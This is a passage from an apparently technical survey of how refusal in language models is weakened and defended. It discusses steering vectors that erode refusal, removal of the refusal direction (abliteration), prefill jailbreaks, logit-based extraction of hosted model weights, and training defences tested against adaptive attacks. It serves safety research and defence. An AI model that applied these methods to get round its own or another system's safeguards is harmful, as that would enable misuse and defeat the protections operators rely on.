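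| Model | Least effective single kind | Most effective single kind | Mixture of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.9% | 73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 14.1% | 81.1% |

The low success rates for single kinds of refusal are hard to interpret. Joad and colleagues write that removing the main safety direction made safety refusals collapse and left 30% to 50% of several other kinds in place, but their table gives that direction a success rate of only 2% to 14%. Arditi and colleagues cut refusals in the same Llama model from 95% to 1% with one direction. The two teams used different requests and chose their directions differently, which may explain some of the gap between their results.

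The mixed direction is easier to interpret, and removing that single direction eliminated most refusals in all three models. Refusal can therefore have a complicated internal structure and still be vulnerable to the removal of one well-chosen direction.

Joad and colleagues explain this with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. All 11 kinds of refusal shared a small core of features, alongside others specific to a subject or style. An attacker who removes the shared features doesn't need to identify the others.

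### Steering that weakens refusal by accident

Many people steer models for ordinary purposes, such as making them more truthful or less inclined to flatter, but a vector meant for one of these purposes can still overlap with the refusal direction. In the two-number example, adding $v = (-2, 5)$ to $(3,4)$ gives $(1,9)$. Most of the change is in the second number, but the first, which is the part along the refusal direction, drops from 3 to 1, the average for a harmless request.

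In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (March 2026), Li, Fastowski and colleagues looked for this effect in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They made vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness by comparing a model's activations on pairs of multiple-choice answers, one showing the trait and one showing its opposite. They then sent the models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, either unaltered or with one of two simple text attacks.

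In the most striking example, a self-awareness vector alone raised Qwen 14B's attack success rate from 4% to 42%, and adding a simple text attack raised it to 80%. But without a text attack, steering usually changed the rate by less than 15 points. The study attributes an increase of at most 57 points to steering, so the text attack alone must account for at least 23 of the 80 points.

Some vectors made the models safer, lowering the attack success rate by as much as 50 points. A vector's name predicted its effect poorly. For example, steering towards coordinating with other AIs or towards opposing LGBTQ rights made models more resistant to attacks.

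#### How much the refusal direction explains

A steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction was a much better predictor of its effect. In five of the six models, the cosine similarity between the two accounted for at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects on the attack success rate. Vectors that pointed away from refusal made attacks more successful. The smallest model, Qwen 3B, showed no such relationship. This analysis used the text attack with the clearest effect.

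Li and colleagues then removed the refusal direction from each steering vector before adding it to the model:

$$v' = v - (\hat r \cdot v)\,\hat r.$$

In the earlier example, this changes $(-2,5)$ to $(0,5)$. If the overlap caused the whole effect, removing it should have eliminated the effect. Instead, the average change in attack success rate shrank by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models. Overlap with the refusal direction may therefore mostly indicate that a vector also affects other directions involved in refusal. Alternatively, later layers may reintroduce the refusal component.

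Korznikov and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that random vectors can also weaken refusal and increase compliance with harmful requests, which is further evidence that the known direction can't be the whole explanation. A random vector is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance. In a $d$-dimensional residual stream, their cosine similarity is typically around $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.016 for $d = 4{,}096$. An overlap this small is unlikely to remove much of the refusal signal, so general disruption of the model may play a part.

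#### Vectors from badly fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering vector could transfer this effect to a model without the fine-tuning. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same programming requests, averaged the difference between their activations, scaled it up, and added it to the original model's activations.

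The table gives the share of StrongREJECT requests that received a reply which was both harmful and coherent, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
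| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, so the increase depends on what the models learned during fine-tuning. When the researchers steered too strongly, the replies became incoherent and the rate of harmful replies fell to zero, which a careless evaluator could mistake for safety.

Cao and colleagues conclude that steering can be more dangerous than the fine-tuning it is derived from. But they scaled up the difference that fine-tuning made, so they compared an exaggerated change with the original one. Their tests also measure compliance with harmful requests. The original research on emergent misalignment distinguished it from jailbreaking, because a misaligned model may still refuse such requests. The results are therefore stronger evidence that these vectors weaken refusal than that they reproduce the wider misbehaviour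 seen in emergent misalignment.

This would be a roundabout method for an attacker, who could use the refusal direction without fine-tuning anything. The bigger risk is to people who don't want to weaken refusal, including anyone who downloads a steering vector made by someone else. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone can tamper with a shared vector so that it weakens refusals while still working as advertised.

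#### Separating out the safety cost

In August 2026, Li and Kasneci proposed a way to reduce this accidental damage. Instead of removing the known refusal direction from a steering vector, they use optimisation to find another direction $u$ to remove:

$$\min_u\; L_{\text{safety}}(u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{effect}}(u) \le \varepsilon, \quad L_{\text{false}}(u) \le 0.$$

$L_{\text{safety}}$ measures how much the edited vector reduces refusal of harmful requests compared with the unsteered model. $L_{\text{effect}}$ measures how far the steered behaviour departs from what the original vector produces, and $L_{\text{false}}$ measures any increase in refusals of harmless requests.

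The vectors tested were for power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The table gives the attack success rate averaged over these three traits and seven conditions, one with unaltered requests and six with different text attacks.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Refusal direction removed from vector | Learned direction removed from vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
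| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The method also worked against three kinds of text attack that Li and Kasneci had not used in the optimisation. On average, the edited vectors kept 88% of the intended effect on Qwen 14B and slightly strengthened it on the other two models. Compared with the original vectors, they raised false refusals on a set of borderline harmless requests by at most about four percentage points.

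Li and Kasneci conclude that the loss of safety can largely be separated from the intended effect. But both Qwen models became more resistant than they had been without steering, so the edited vectors must add some refusal, not just avoid removing it, and the optimisation rewards this. The result also depends heavily on the two limits. When the researchers dropped both for one vector on Llama, false refusals rose by 50 percentage points and the steering no longer had its intended effect.

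Someone who hosts a steered model can use this method to preserve its refusals. But a local user who wants to bypass them can use the original vector or remove the refusal direction from the model's activations.

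## Closed-model features that give back some of this control

A hosted service normally accepts only input such as text, so its customers can't feed in soft prompts or steer activations. But providers have offered limited versions of some of a local user's other controls, because they are also useful for building ordinary software. Customers use them through the provider's API, the interface that lets their programs send requests to a hosted model.

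### Prefilling the reply

Anthropic's older API for Claude took each conversation as a single piece of text. Customers wrote the role labels and system prompt into that text themselves, which gave them something close to a local user's control over the chat template. The newer API takes a list of messages, each with a role, and a separate system prompt. It still allowed prefilling. If the last message belonged to the assistant, Claude continued from where that message stopped.

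Anthropic encouraged customers to prefill Claude's replies. Its guide *Prefill Claude's response*, from the time of Claude 2.1, recommends prefilling to steer a reply towards a topic, control its format, or keep Claude in character during role-play. In one example, a customer wants a product's name, size, price and colour as JSON, a data format that other programs can read. The customer prefills an opening brace, and Claude supplies the rest of the data without an introduction. Both this guide and a later version, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, say that a few prefilled sentences can "vastly improve" Claude's performance when it isn't behaving as expected. In January 2025, prefilling also became available for requests that use tools, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

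An attacker could use the same feature to start the model's reply with an agreement to help. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) reported a 100% ASR on every Claude model tested, using either a prefill or a prompt developed on another model. Later models may have been more resistant. As described earlier, Brůna and colleagues got only 1% on Claude Haiku 4.5, which still accepted prefills, though they used a different list of requests and tried each one once.

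#### The withdrawal in February 2026

Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, was the first Anthropic model to reject prefills. It and the models that followed return an error if a request ends with a partial reply.

Anthropic explains in *Prompting best practices* that models have become more intelligent and better at following instructions, so "most use cases of prefill no longer require it". The guide suggests a replacement for each common use. For example, customers who prefilled a brace to get JSON can ask for structured output, and those who wanted to skip an introduction can say so in the system prompt.

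One of the listed uses of prefilling is close to an attack. Some customers prefilled replies to get around unnecessary refusals, and Anthropic tells them that clear prompting should now be enough because Claude is much better at refusing appropriately. A prefill that gets past a mistaken refusal may also get past a justified one, so it would make sense for a provider to withdraw the feature once mistaken refusals became rare. Anthropic's explanation makes no safety argument, and it is unclear whether this influenced the decision.

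#### What a hosted prefill lacked

Even while Anthropic offered prefilling, it was more limited than prefilling a model run locally. Anthropic did not support it with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before it answers. Someone running a model locally can prefill both the reasoning and the answer.

The withdrawal applies only to the last message, so customers can still include earlier messages that they attribute to Claude. This has legitimate uses, such as showing the model examples of good replies. But inventing earlier messages was the most effective single change in Shen and colleagues' template search on Llama 2 7B, although that result is weak evidence of how current Claude models would respond.

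Anthropic has since restricted how customers can edit a conversation that contains Claude's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the API checks whether anything before a block of reasoning has changed since the model produced it. If something has, the API rejects the request by default for accounts created since the end of August 2026, though customers can choose to have the affected reasoning dropped instead. Either way, they can't change the question and keep the reasoning that followed from the original, which is easy to do with a model running on a local machine.

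Prefilling remained available on some hosted services. Brůna and colleagues used it in 2026 on DeepSeek V4 Flash through a provider's interface. If the host stopped accepting prefills, it would prevent little misuse by people with suitable hardware, because the model has open weights and they could download it and prefill it themselves.

### Token probabilities and biases

Some APIs can return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. A company that uses a model to sort email might want to know whether the model gave "spam" a probability of 51% or 99%, so that a person can check the doubtful cases. Some APIs also accept a bias, a number that the service adds to a chosen token's logit, for example to discourage the model from using a particular word.

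These features resemble reading the logits and changing the decoding on a local machine, but the service typically returns only the top few probabilities, and a bias stays the same for the whole reply. The weak-to-strong attack needs the scores of all possible next tokens at each step, and a different adjustment each time.

Partial access can still help an attacker. Andriushchenko and colleagues used token probabilities to search for prompts, keeping changes that made a compliant first word more likely. Without the probabilities, an attacker can't tell from a refusal how close the model came to complying.

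#### Recovering part of a production model

In 2024, researchers showed that probabilities and biases together could reveal part of a hosted model's weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, exploited the way a model calculates its logits. The last step multiplies the final vector $h$, which has $d$ numbers, by a matrix $W$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary:

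$$z = W h.$$

A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while $d$ is only a few thousand, so the 100,000 logits can vary in only $d$ independent ways.

Suppose there are four tokens and $d = 2$. If one request produces the logits $(1, 0, 1, 2)$ and another produces $(0, 1, 1, -1)$, every other list of logits must be a weighted sum of these two. For example, $(2, 1, 3, 3)$ is twice the first plus the second. Someone who collects more lists will find that they all have this form and conclude that $d = 2$. The lists also determine $W$, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

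The API returned probabilities for only the top few tokens, but a large enough bias could lift any token into that group. The researchers could then correct for the bias and repeat this for the rest of the vocabulary.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole matrix for two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They found that $d$ was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage, and estimated that recovering GPT-3.5 Turbo's matrix would cost under $2,000. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used a similar method in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* to estimate that $d$ was about 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

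After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, OpenAI stopped biases from affecting the probabilities its API returns, and Google changed its API too. These changes made the attack harder but did not prevent it, since the researchers also described slower versions that need only biases and the model's chosen token.

The recovered matrix is only the last of a model's many layers, so an attacker can't use it to run the model or to remove a refusal direction from earlier layers. The attack matters here mainly because the providers could respond by changing the service for every customer at once.

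#### Sampling settings

Anthropic also gave customers control over temperature, top-p and top-k, then gradually removed it. In May 2025, it lowered the default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all its models to improve answers and reduce errors in tool use.

That small change could affect rare replies. Suppose a model gives a refusing token a probability of 99.2% and a complying token 0.8%. With top-p at 0.999, the program keeps both, and about one reply in 125 starts by complying. With top-p at 0.99, the refusing token alone meets the threshold, so the program discards the complying token, and repeating the request will never produce it.

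At the time, customers could change the setting back. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, and several later models reject any value other than the default. Customers can still send a request many times, but they can't make the sampling more random to get unusual replies.

### Structured output

Software that uses a model's reply often needs it in an exact format, because one missing bracket can make the reply unreadable to the program. With structured output, the customer supplies a schema that describes the fields the reply must contain, and the service guarantees a reply that fits it. Anthropic introduced this as a trial feature in November 2025 and made it generally available in January 2026, a week before Opus 4.6 stopped accepting prefills.

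Structured output is the hosted counterpart of the grammar masks described earlier. Local users can apply any grammar and change it at any point in the reply, but customers of a hosted service can use only the kinds of schema the provider accepts. The provider can also inspect every schema together with the prompt and the reply.

*When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and the study of malicious code discussed earlier (Zhang and colleagues) both report high attack success rates on hosted models through this kind of feature. Moving customers from prefills to structured output therefore replaces one exposed control with another, although a provider has more opportunity to check a schema than a local model's developer does.

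A related feature, forced tool use, requires the model to reply by calling one of the customer's tools, such as a search function or a database. Anthropic's newest models don't support this either. Anthropic recommends letting the model decide whether to call a tool and enforcing only the format of any call, so the model can always answer in ordinary text.

### Fine-tuning through an API

Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own examples, perhaps to teach it a company's writing style. This changes the weights, as ordinary fine-tuning does on a local model, so it isn't an inference-time control.

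With a hosted model, the customer can use the new version but never receives its weights. The provider can reject the training data, add safety examples to it, test the result before making it available, or delete it later. Hossain and colleagues point out that these defences depend on the provider staying in control.

### What a provider can change after release

Anthropic's record shows how much a provider can change the available controls in a year. Each row of the table lists a control, its local equivalent, and a Claude model that rejects it.

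| Control | Local equivalent | Model that rejects it | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling the reply | Writing the start of the reply | Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 |
| Changing temperature, top-p or top-k | Changing the sampling settings | Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 |
| Turning reasoning off | Leaving the reasoning stage empty | Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 |
| Forcing a tool call | Enforcing a grammar | Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 |

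Anthropic doesn't describe this as a plan to close off attacks. It says, for instance, that letting Claude decide how much to reason gives better performance. Still, the change in the third row removes an option that greatly weakened GPT-OSS's resistance to prefills in Struppek and colleagues' tests. A similar option might have had a much smaller effect on Claude.

The withdrawals are also incomplete. Claude Opus 5, which came out after Fable 5, lets customers turn reasoning off at all but its highest effort settings. Models from before Opus 4.6 still accept prefills, but Anthropic regularly retires old models, after which every request to them through its API returns an error. It retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026 and is due to retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November.

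A provider can also leave a feature in place and add checks around it. Claude Fable 5 runs safety classifiers on each request and as the model writes its reply, and Anthropic keeps the data for 30 days. Since September 2026, the company has again charged for requests in some categories, including biology, that the service refuses before producing any output. Refused requests also count towards a customer's usage limits. An attacker who tries the same request hundreds of times therefore pays for many of the failures and leaves a record of them, whereas repeated attempts on a local machine take only computing time.

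Companies that resell access to Claude complicate enforcement, because many people may be using one account. In October 2026, Anthropic introduced profiles that let a reseller identify which of its customers sent each request. Anthropic can then ban that customer without cutting off the reseller's other customers. Anthropic can also restrict who has access to a model. Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, but only organisations that Anthropic has verified can use it.

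These powers have drawbacks. Changes to an API break customers' software, and stored requests are a privacy concern. Zhang and colleagues assume that a defender can't rely on filters, because the added delay may be undesirable for a hosted model and because the developer of a local model has no control over how users run it. A hosted provider that leaves out a filter to avoid the delay can still add one after an attack becomes public.

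A developer who has released weights can publish a safer successor, and the larger hosting companies may switch to it, but the developer can't remove the copies that people already have. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking is highly vulnerable to prefills, and Moonshot AI can't stop a local copy from accepting them, whereas Anthropic could do so for the models it hosts.

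## Training refusal to survive white-box access

Most methods for hardening a model before release simulate interference during training and teach the model to refuse despite it. The kind of interference each method simulates largely determines which attacks it resists.

### Refusing after a harmful opening

The simplest interference to simulate is a prefill. Qi and colleagues, whose training cut the success rate of prefills on Llama 2 7B to below 5%, used examples that each contain a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. They put the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer at the start of the reply and trained the model to continue with the refusal, by minimising

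$$-\ln P(r \mid x, h_{\le k}).$$

Half of the time $k$ is zero, which is ordinary refusal training. Otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100, so the model has to learn to recover at many points. The training data combined only 256 of these examples with harmless requests paired with the model's own earlier answers. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

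The training also weakened attacks that it hadn't simulated. On AdvBench, the ASR of an attack that optimises a string of text fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. On MaliciousInstruct, the ASR of an attack that varies the sampling settings fell from 84.3% to 1.0%. These results support the claim that the attacks exploit a common weakness, although the optimised strings still worked on nearly a fifth of AdvBench requests.

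In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tried much longer prefills. They fine-tuned a GPT model to write harmful answers averaging over 3,500 tokens and used the beginnings of these answers as prefills. After 500 tokens of harmful text, the ordinary Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of four lists of requests, while a version trained with Qi and colleagues' method refused 47% to 61% of the time. The training helps with very long prefills but doesn't make the model refuse reliably. This is more of a stress test than a practical attack, because someone who can supply 500 tokens of a harmful answer already has much of what they wanted.

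#### Checking again during the reply

Zhang and colleagues propose a defence that does not change the weights. At intervals during a reply, the program running the model makes a temporary copy of the conversation and adds the chat template's markers for the start of a new assistant turn. These markers come just before a refusal in much of a model's safety training, so they often prompt it to refuse even in the middle of a harmful answer. If the model starts to refuse within the next 20 tokens in the copy, the program stops the real reply.

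A faster version reads the activations at the added markers and uses a simple classifier to decide whether the reply is harmful. On Gemma 2 9B with 500-token prefills, the first version stopped 79% to 94% of replies, and the classifier stopped almost all of them. The classifier still stopped about 90% after the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmful answers.

These checks don't restrain a local user, who can run the model without them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the method for operators who control the software that runs the model. But the experiment shows that a model's activations can still mark an answer as harmful while the model is writing it. The remaining problem for hardening is to make that information affect the reply without help from outside the model.

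### Training against disturbed activations

Latent adversarial training simulates an attacker who changes the residual stream. In Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, each training step has two parts. First, the program searches for a small change $\delta$ to the activations that makes a harmful answer $\tilde y$ as likely as possible:

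$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\, \tilde y\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ stands for the layers before the change, $g_\theta$ for the layers after it, and $L$ for the loss, which is low when the model considers an answer likely. The program then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make a refusal $y$ more likely despite the disturbance:

$$\min_\theta L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta^*),\, y\big).$$

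The researchers disturbed four layers at once, only at the token positions of the request, and combined this with similar training on the input embeddings. On Llama 3 8B, further refusal training alone cut the ASR of prefills from 48.8% to 13.5%, and adding the disturbances cut it to 6.8%. The model's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The true success rates may be lower. From reading replies, Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of those their judge counted as harmful were false positives.

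The limit $\epsilon$ on the size of the disturbance may explain why this training misses some attacks. In the earlier two-number example, the model refuses at $(3,4)$ and helps at $(1,4)$. If $\epsilon = 1$, training can teach it to refuse anywhere within 1 of $(3,4)$, such as at $(2,4)$. An attacker who projects out the refusal direction moves the activation to $(0,4)$, which is 3 away from $(3,4)$ and may lie well outside the region covered in training.

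Later tests fit this explanation. Brugere and colleagues applied latent adversarial training to eight models and scored the harm in their replies from 0 to 1. The training cut the average score under prefill attacks from 0.339 to 0.003, but the average with the refusal direction removed fell only from 0.455 to 0.436.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced circuit breakers, a training method that changes the model's activations on harmful text so that they no longer resemble the original model's, while keeping its activations on harmless text close to what they were. A model that begins a harmful answer should then become incoherent, even if it doesn't refuse. The paper tested the method on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B against attacks that included soft prompts and steering, and reported that soft prompts succeeded on 15.7% of requests for Mistral and 9.6%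 for Llama.

### Making harmful fine-tuning fail

Two other defences, TAR and SEAM, are designed to withstand an attacker who changes the weights. TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), simulates this attacker during training. It takes the current weights $\theta$, runs several steps of harmful fine-tuning on a copy, and measures how harmful the result is. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage next time:

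$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L_{\text{harm}}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $A(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attack, $L_{\text{harm}}$ is low if that model still refuses, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ penalises the loss of ordinary abilities.

The paper reports tests of TAR against 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks in each of three dangerous fields, usually with 500 steps per attack. TAR withstood many more attacks than earlier safeguards, but it was less consistent when the attacker trained only a small set of parameters or used some learning rates that the simulation hadn't covered. The paper excludes jailbreaks from its threat model and recommends defending against them in future work.

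SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning damage the whole model. Fine-tuning moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient of the loss. SEAM trains the model so that the gradients for harmful and harmless text point in opposite directions, by minimising their cosine similarity:

$$L_{\text{SD}} = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{harmful}},\; \nabla_\theta L_{\text{harmless}}\big).$$

Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients of its loss are $(1,0)$ on harmful text and $(-1,0)$ on harmless text. Fine-tuning on harmful text lowers the first weight, which improves the model's predictions of harmful text but worsens its predictions of harmless text by about the same amount.

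An inference-time attacker never takes such a step, so the trap isn't triggered. TAR likewise simulates only attacks that fine-tune the weights.

#### What happened under abliteration

In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with SEAM and TAR and attacked them with abliteration, removing a refusal direction from one layer at a time. They tried three strengths at each of 32 layers and counted the attack on a request as successful if any of the 96 attempts worked. The table gives attack success rates before and after abliteration.

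| Requests | Original model | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

The SEAM results are convincing even though the attack had many tries, because it still reached success rates of 69%, 95% and 90% on the three lists with only five settings, which the researchers had chosen using other requests.

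TAR's results are harder to interpret. On BeaverTails, a setting chosen at random succeeded 5% of the time, the same as no attack, and the setting that worked best on other requests succeeded 6% of the time. The 26% comes from trying all 96 settings. The paper gives no baseline for 96 tries without an attack, so it is unclear how much of the increase is due to abliteration.

The HarmBench figure for TAR is also doubtful. The main results give 33%, but two other tables give 77% for what the paper describes as the same full search. The 77% is more plausible, because one of those tables reports 40% for a single setting chosen in advance, and the best of all 96 settings can't score lower than any one of them. The AdvBench figure also differs, at 62% in one place and 68% in another. Kuo and colleagues explain neither discrepancy.

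Even if the lower figures are right, TAR's resistance came with a large loss of capability in this experiment. The model's MMLU score was 47.4%, compared with 68.0% for the original and 63.0% with SEAM, so some of the reduction in harmful replies may come from the model being worse at answering any question. It also gave harmful replies to 29% of HarmBench's requests without any attack, far more than the original model did.

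### Training against abliteration

Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which adds the missing attack to training. ART estimates a refusal direction at every layer and finds the layer where removing it makes harmful answers most likely. It removes the direction there, calculates an update that would make harmful answers less likely in the altered model, and applies that update to the original weights. A second part of the training preserves the model's ordinary replies.

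The table shows the ASR on BeaverTails for Llama 3.1 8B. In the fine-tuning attack, a tenth of the training examples were harmful.

| Training | After fine-tuning | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART helped against abliteration but not against fine-tuning, while TAR mainly helped against fine-tuning. Combining them gave some protection against both, though abliteration still worked on two-thirds of requests. The 83% for TAR is much higher than the 26% in the earlier table, although both figures are for abliteration on BeaverTails. The experiments used different judges, which may explain much of the gap.

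According to the paper's summary, ART lowers success rates by 10 to 20 points, but the drops in the detailed results vary more widely. On Llama, ART cut abliteration's success rate by 34 points when used alone and by 16 when added to TAR. On a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, ART alone cut the rate from 93% to 49%, but the model also went from refusing no harmless requests to refusing 11% of them.

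#### Hiding the refusal direction

ART leaves the refusal direction easy to estimate, while INSEP, the defence by Brugere and colleagues, is meant to hide it. Let $p$ be a prompt's position along the direction that separates the average harmful prompt from the average harmless one. INSEP measures how distinct the two groups are with

$$d = \frac{(\bar p_{\text{harmful}} - \bar p_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\text{Var}(p_{\text{harmful}}) + \text{Var}(p_{\text{harmless}})}$$

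and trains the model to make $d$ small. Say harmful prompts average 3 along the direction and harmless ones 1, with a variance of 0.5 in each group. Then $d = 4/1 = 4$. If training moves the averages to 2.1 and 1.9 and raises both variances to 1, $d$ falls to $0.04/2 = 0.02$. Simply shrinking all the activations wouldn't help, because halving every number divides both the top and the bottom of the fraction by four.

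At each training step, the program picks the prompts that are easiest to tell apart, so the model can't improve its score by confusing only the prompts that are hard to distinguish. Other parts of the training keep the model refusing harmful requests, even after a prefill, and answering harmless ones. In an experiment on Qwen2.5 7B, leaving out the term for $d$ substantially increased the harm from three of the four attacks that edit the weights.

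Harmful and harmless prompts remain distinguishable elsewhere in the model. In a small Llama model, the probability that a random harmful prompt lay further along the estimated direction than a random harmless one fell from 99.7% to 48.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance. But the researchers found another direction that still separated the two groups 99.9% of the time. Removing it didn't defeat the defence, perhaps because it tracked the prompts' subject matter rather than the decision to refuse.

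Kuo and colleagues found that the models that best resisted abliteration also separated harmful from harmless requests most clearly, and they suggest that a strong safeguard needs this ability. INSEP removes some of this separation, but only along the direction that the attacker estimates. The model can still use differences along other directions to decide whether to refuse, so the two papers may not conflict.

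### When low harm means a broken model

A model that answers every request with gibberish would get an excellent score on a test that measures only harm. Brugere and colleagues therefore combine three quantities into a composite score:

$$C = (1 - \text{harm}) \times \min(\text{coherence}, \text{directness}, 1 - \text{over-refusal}) \times \min\Big(1, \frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{original}}}\Big).$$

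Coherence is the share of replies that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that address the question. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but harmful-sounding prompts that the model refuses. Taking the minimum of the three prevents fluent writing from offsetting evasive replies.

AMRA, a defence that plants false signals for the attacker to remove, would rank first on Gemma 2 2B if the evaluation reported only harm. Its average harm score under attack was 0.007, compared with 0.060 for INSEP. But only 17% of its replies addressed the question, and it kept just 49% of the original model's MMLU score. Its composite score was therefore about $0.993 \times 0.17 \times 0.49 = 0.083$, compared with 0.850 for INSEP.

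The full comparison covers seven defences and five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks are variants of abliteration, one of which automatically searches for the most effective settings, and the fifth is a prefill. The table gives averages over the models, and its last column uses only the most harmful attack on each model.

| Defence | Harm, average attack | Composite, average attack | Composite, worst attack |
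|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

Booster is another defence against fine-tuning, and ReFAT trains a model to refuse while the refusal direction is missing. The last column is the most relevant to released weights, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best. INSEP's lead is even larger in that column. The composite score can also be misleadingly high for a dangerous model. An undefended model averages 0.469 because it remains coherent and capable, even though it gives harmful answers under attack.

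INSEP didn't work equally well on every model. With INSEP, Mistral 7B had harm scores from 0.231 to 0.373, depending on the attack, and Phi-4 refused about 22% of the harmless prompts.

The comparison probably overstates INSEP's lead over its rivals, because each rival ran with its published default settings, which suited some models badly. On Qwen2.5 7B, circuit breakers with default settings did no better than no defence. After a search over 100 versions, the best composite score rose from 0.459 to 0.763 for circuit breakers and from 0.864 to 0.949 for INSEP, which cut INSEP's lead by more than half.

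In that search, the tuned circuit-breaker model had harm scores below 0.04 for four of the five attacks, but 0.824 for the fifth, plain removal of the refusal direction. Its composite score looks good only because the successful attack counts for one-fifth of the average.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

An adaptive attacker knows which defence a model has and adjusts the attack to it. Such an attacker is the most realistic threat to released weights, but many evaluations use attacks designed for undefended models.

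Circuit breakers illustrate the difference. One month after the original paper, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) repeated the original soft prompt attack on the same two models and found it very sensitive to its settings. Changing the vectors' optimisation and starting point raised the ASR above 50% on both models, and generating several replies per attack then raised it to 100%. Some of the second increase may be false positives, but the first alone more than tripled the original rate, which shows that the original test greatly overestimated the defence.

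Brugere and colleagues themselves tested INSEP against one adapted attack. The standard version of INSEP hides the refusal direction only at the last token of the prompt, so they let the attacker look for it at any of the last five positions. On Llama 3.2 1B, this raised the worst harm score from 0.146 to 0.328, compared with 0.795 for the undefended model. When they trained INSEP at all five positions, the score fell to 0.133, but the training took 500 steps instead of 150.

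This exchange favoured the defender only because the defender moved last, which the attacker would do after a release. The automated attack in the comparison searches for the best layer and strength, but it starts from the difference between average activations, which is the signal that INSEP suppresses. An attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model wouldn't need that signal. Brugere and colleagues didn't test this kind of attack.

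The prefill test was also limited, because it used only two kinds of opening. INSEP's average harm score on it was 0.036, but the study of 50 models found that a model can resist most openings and still fail against one written specifically for that model.

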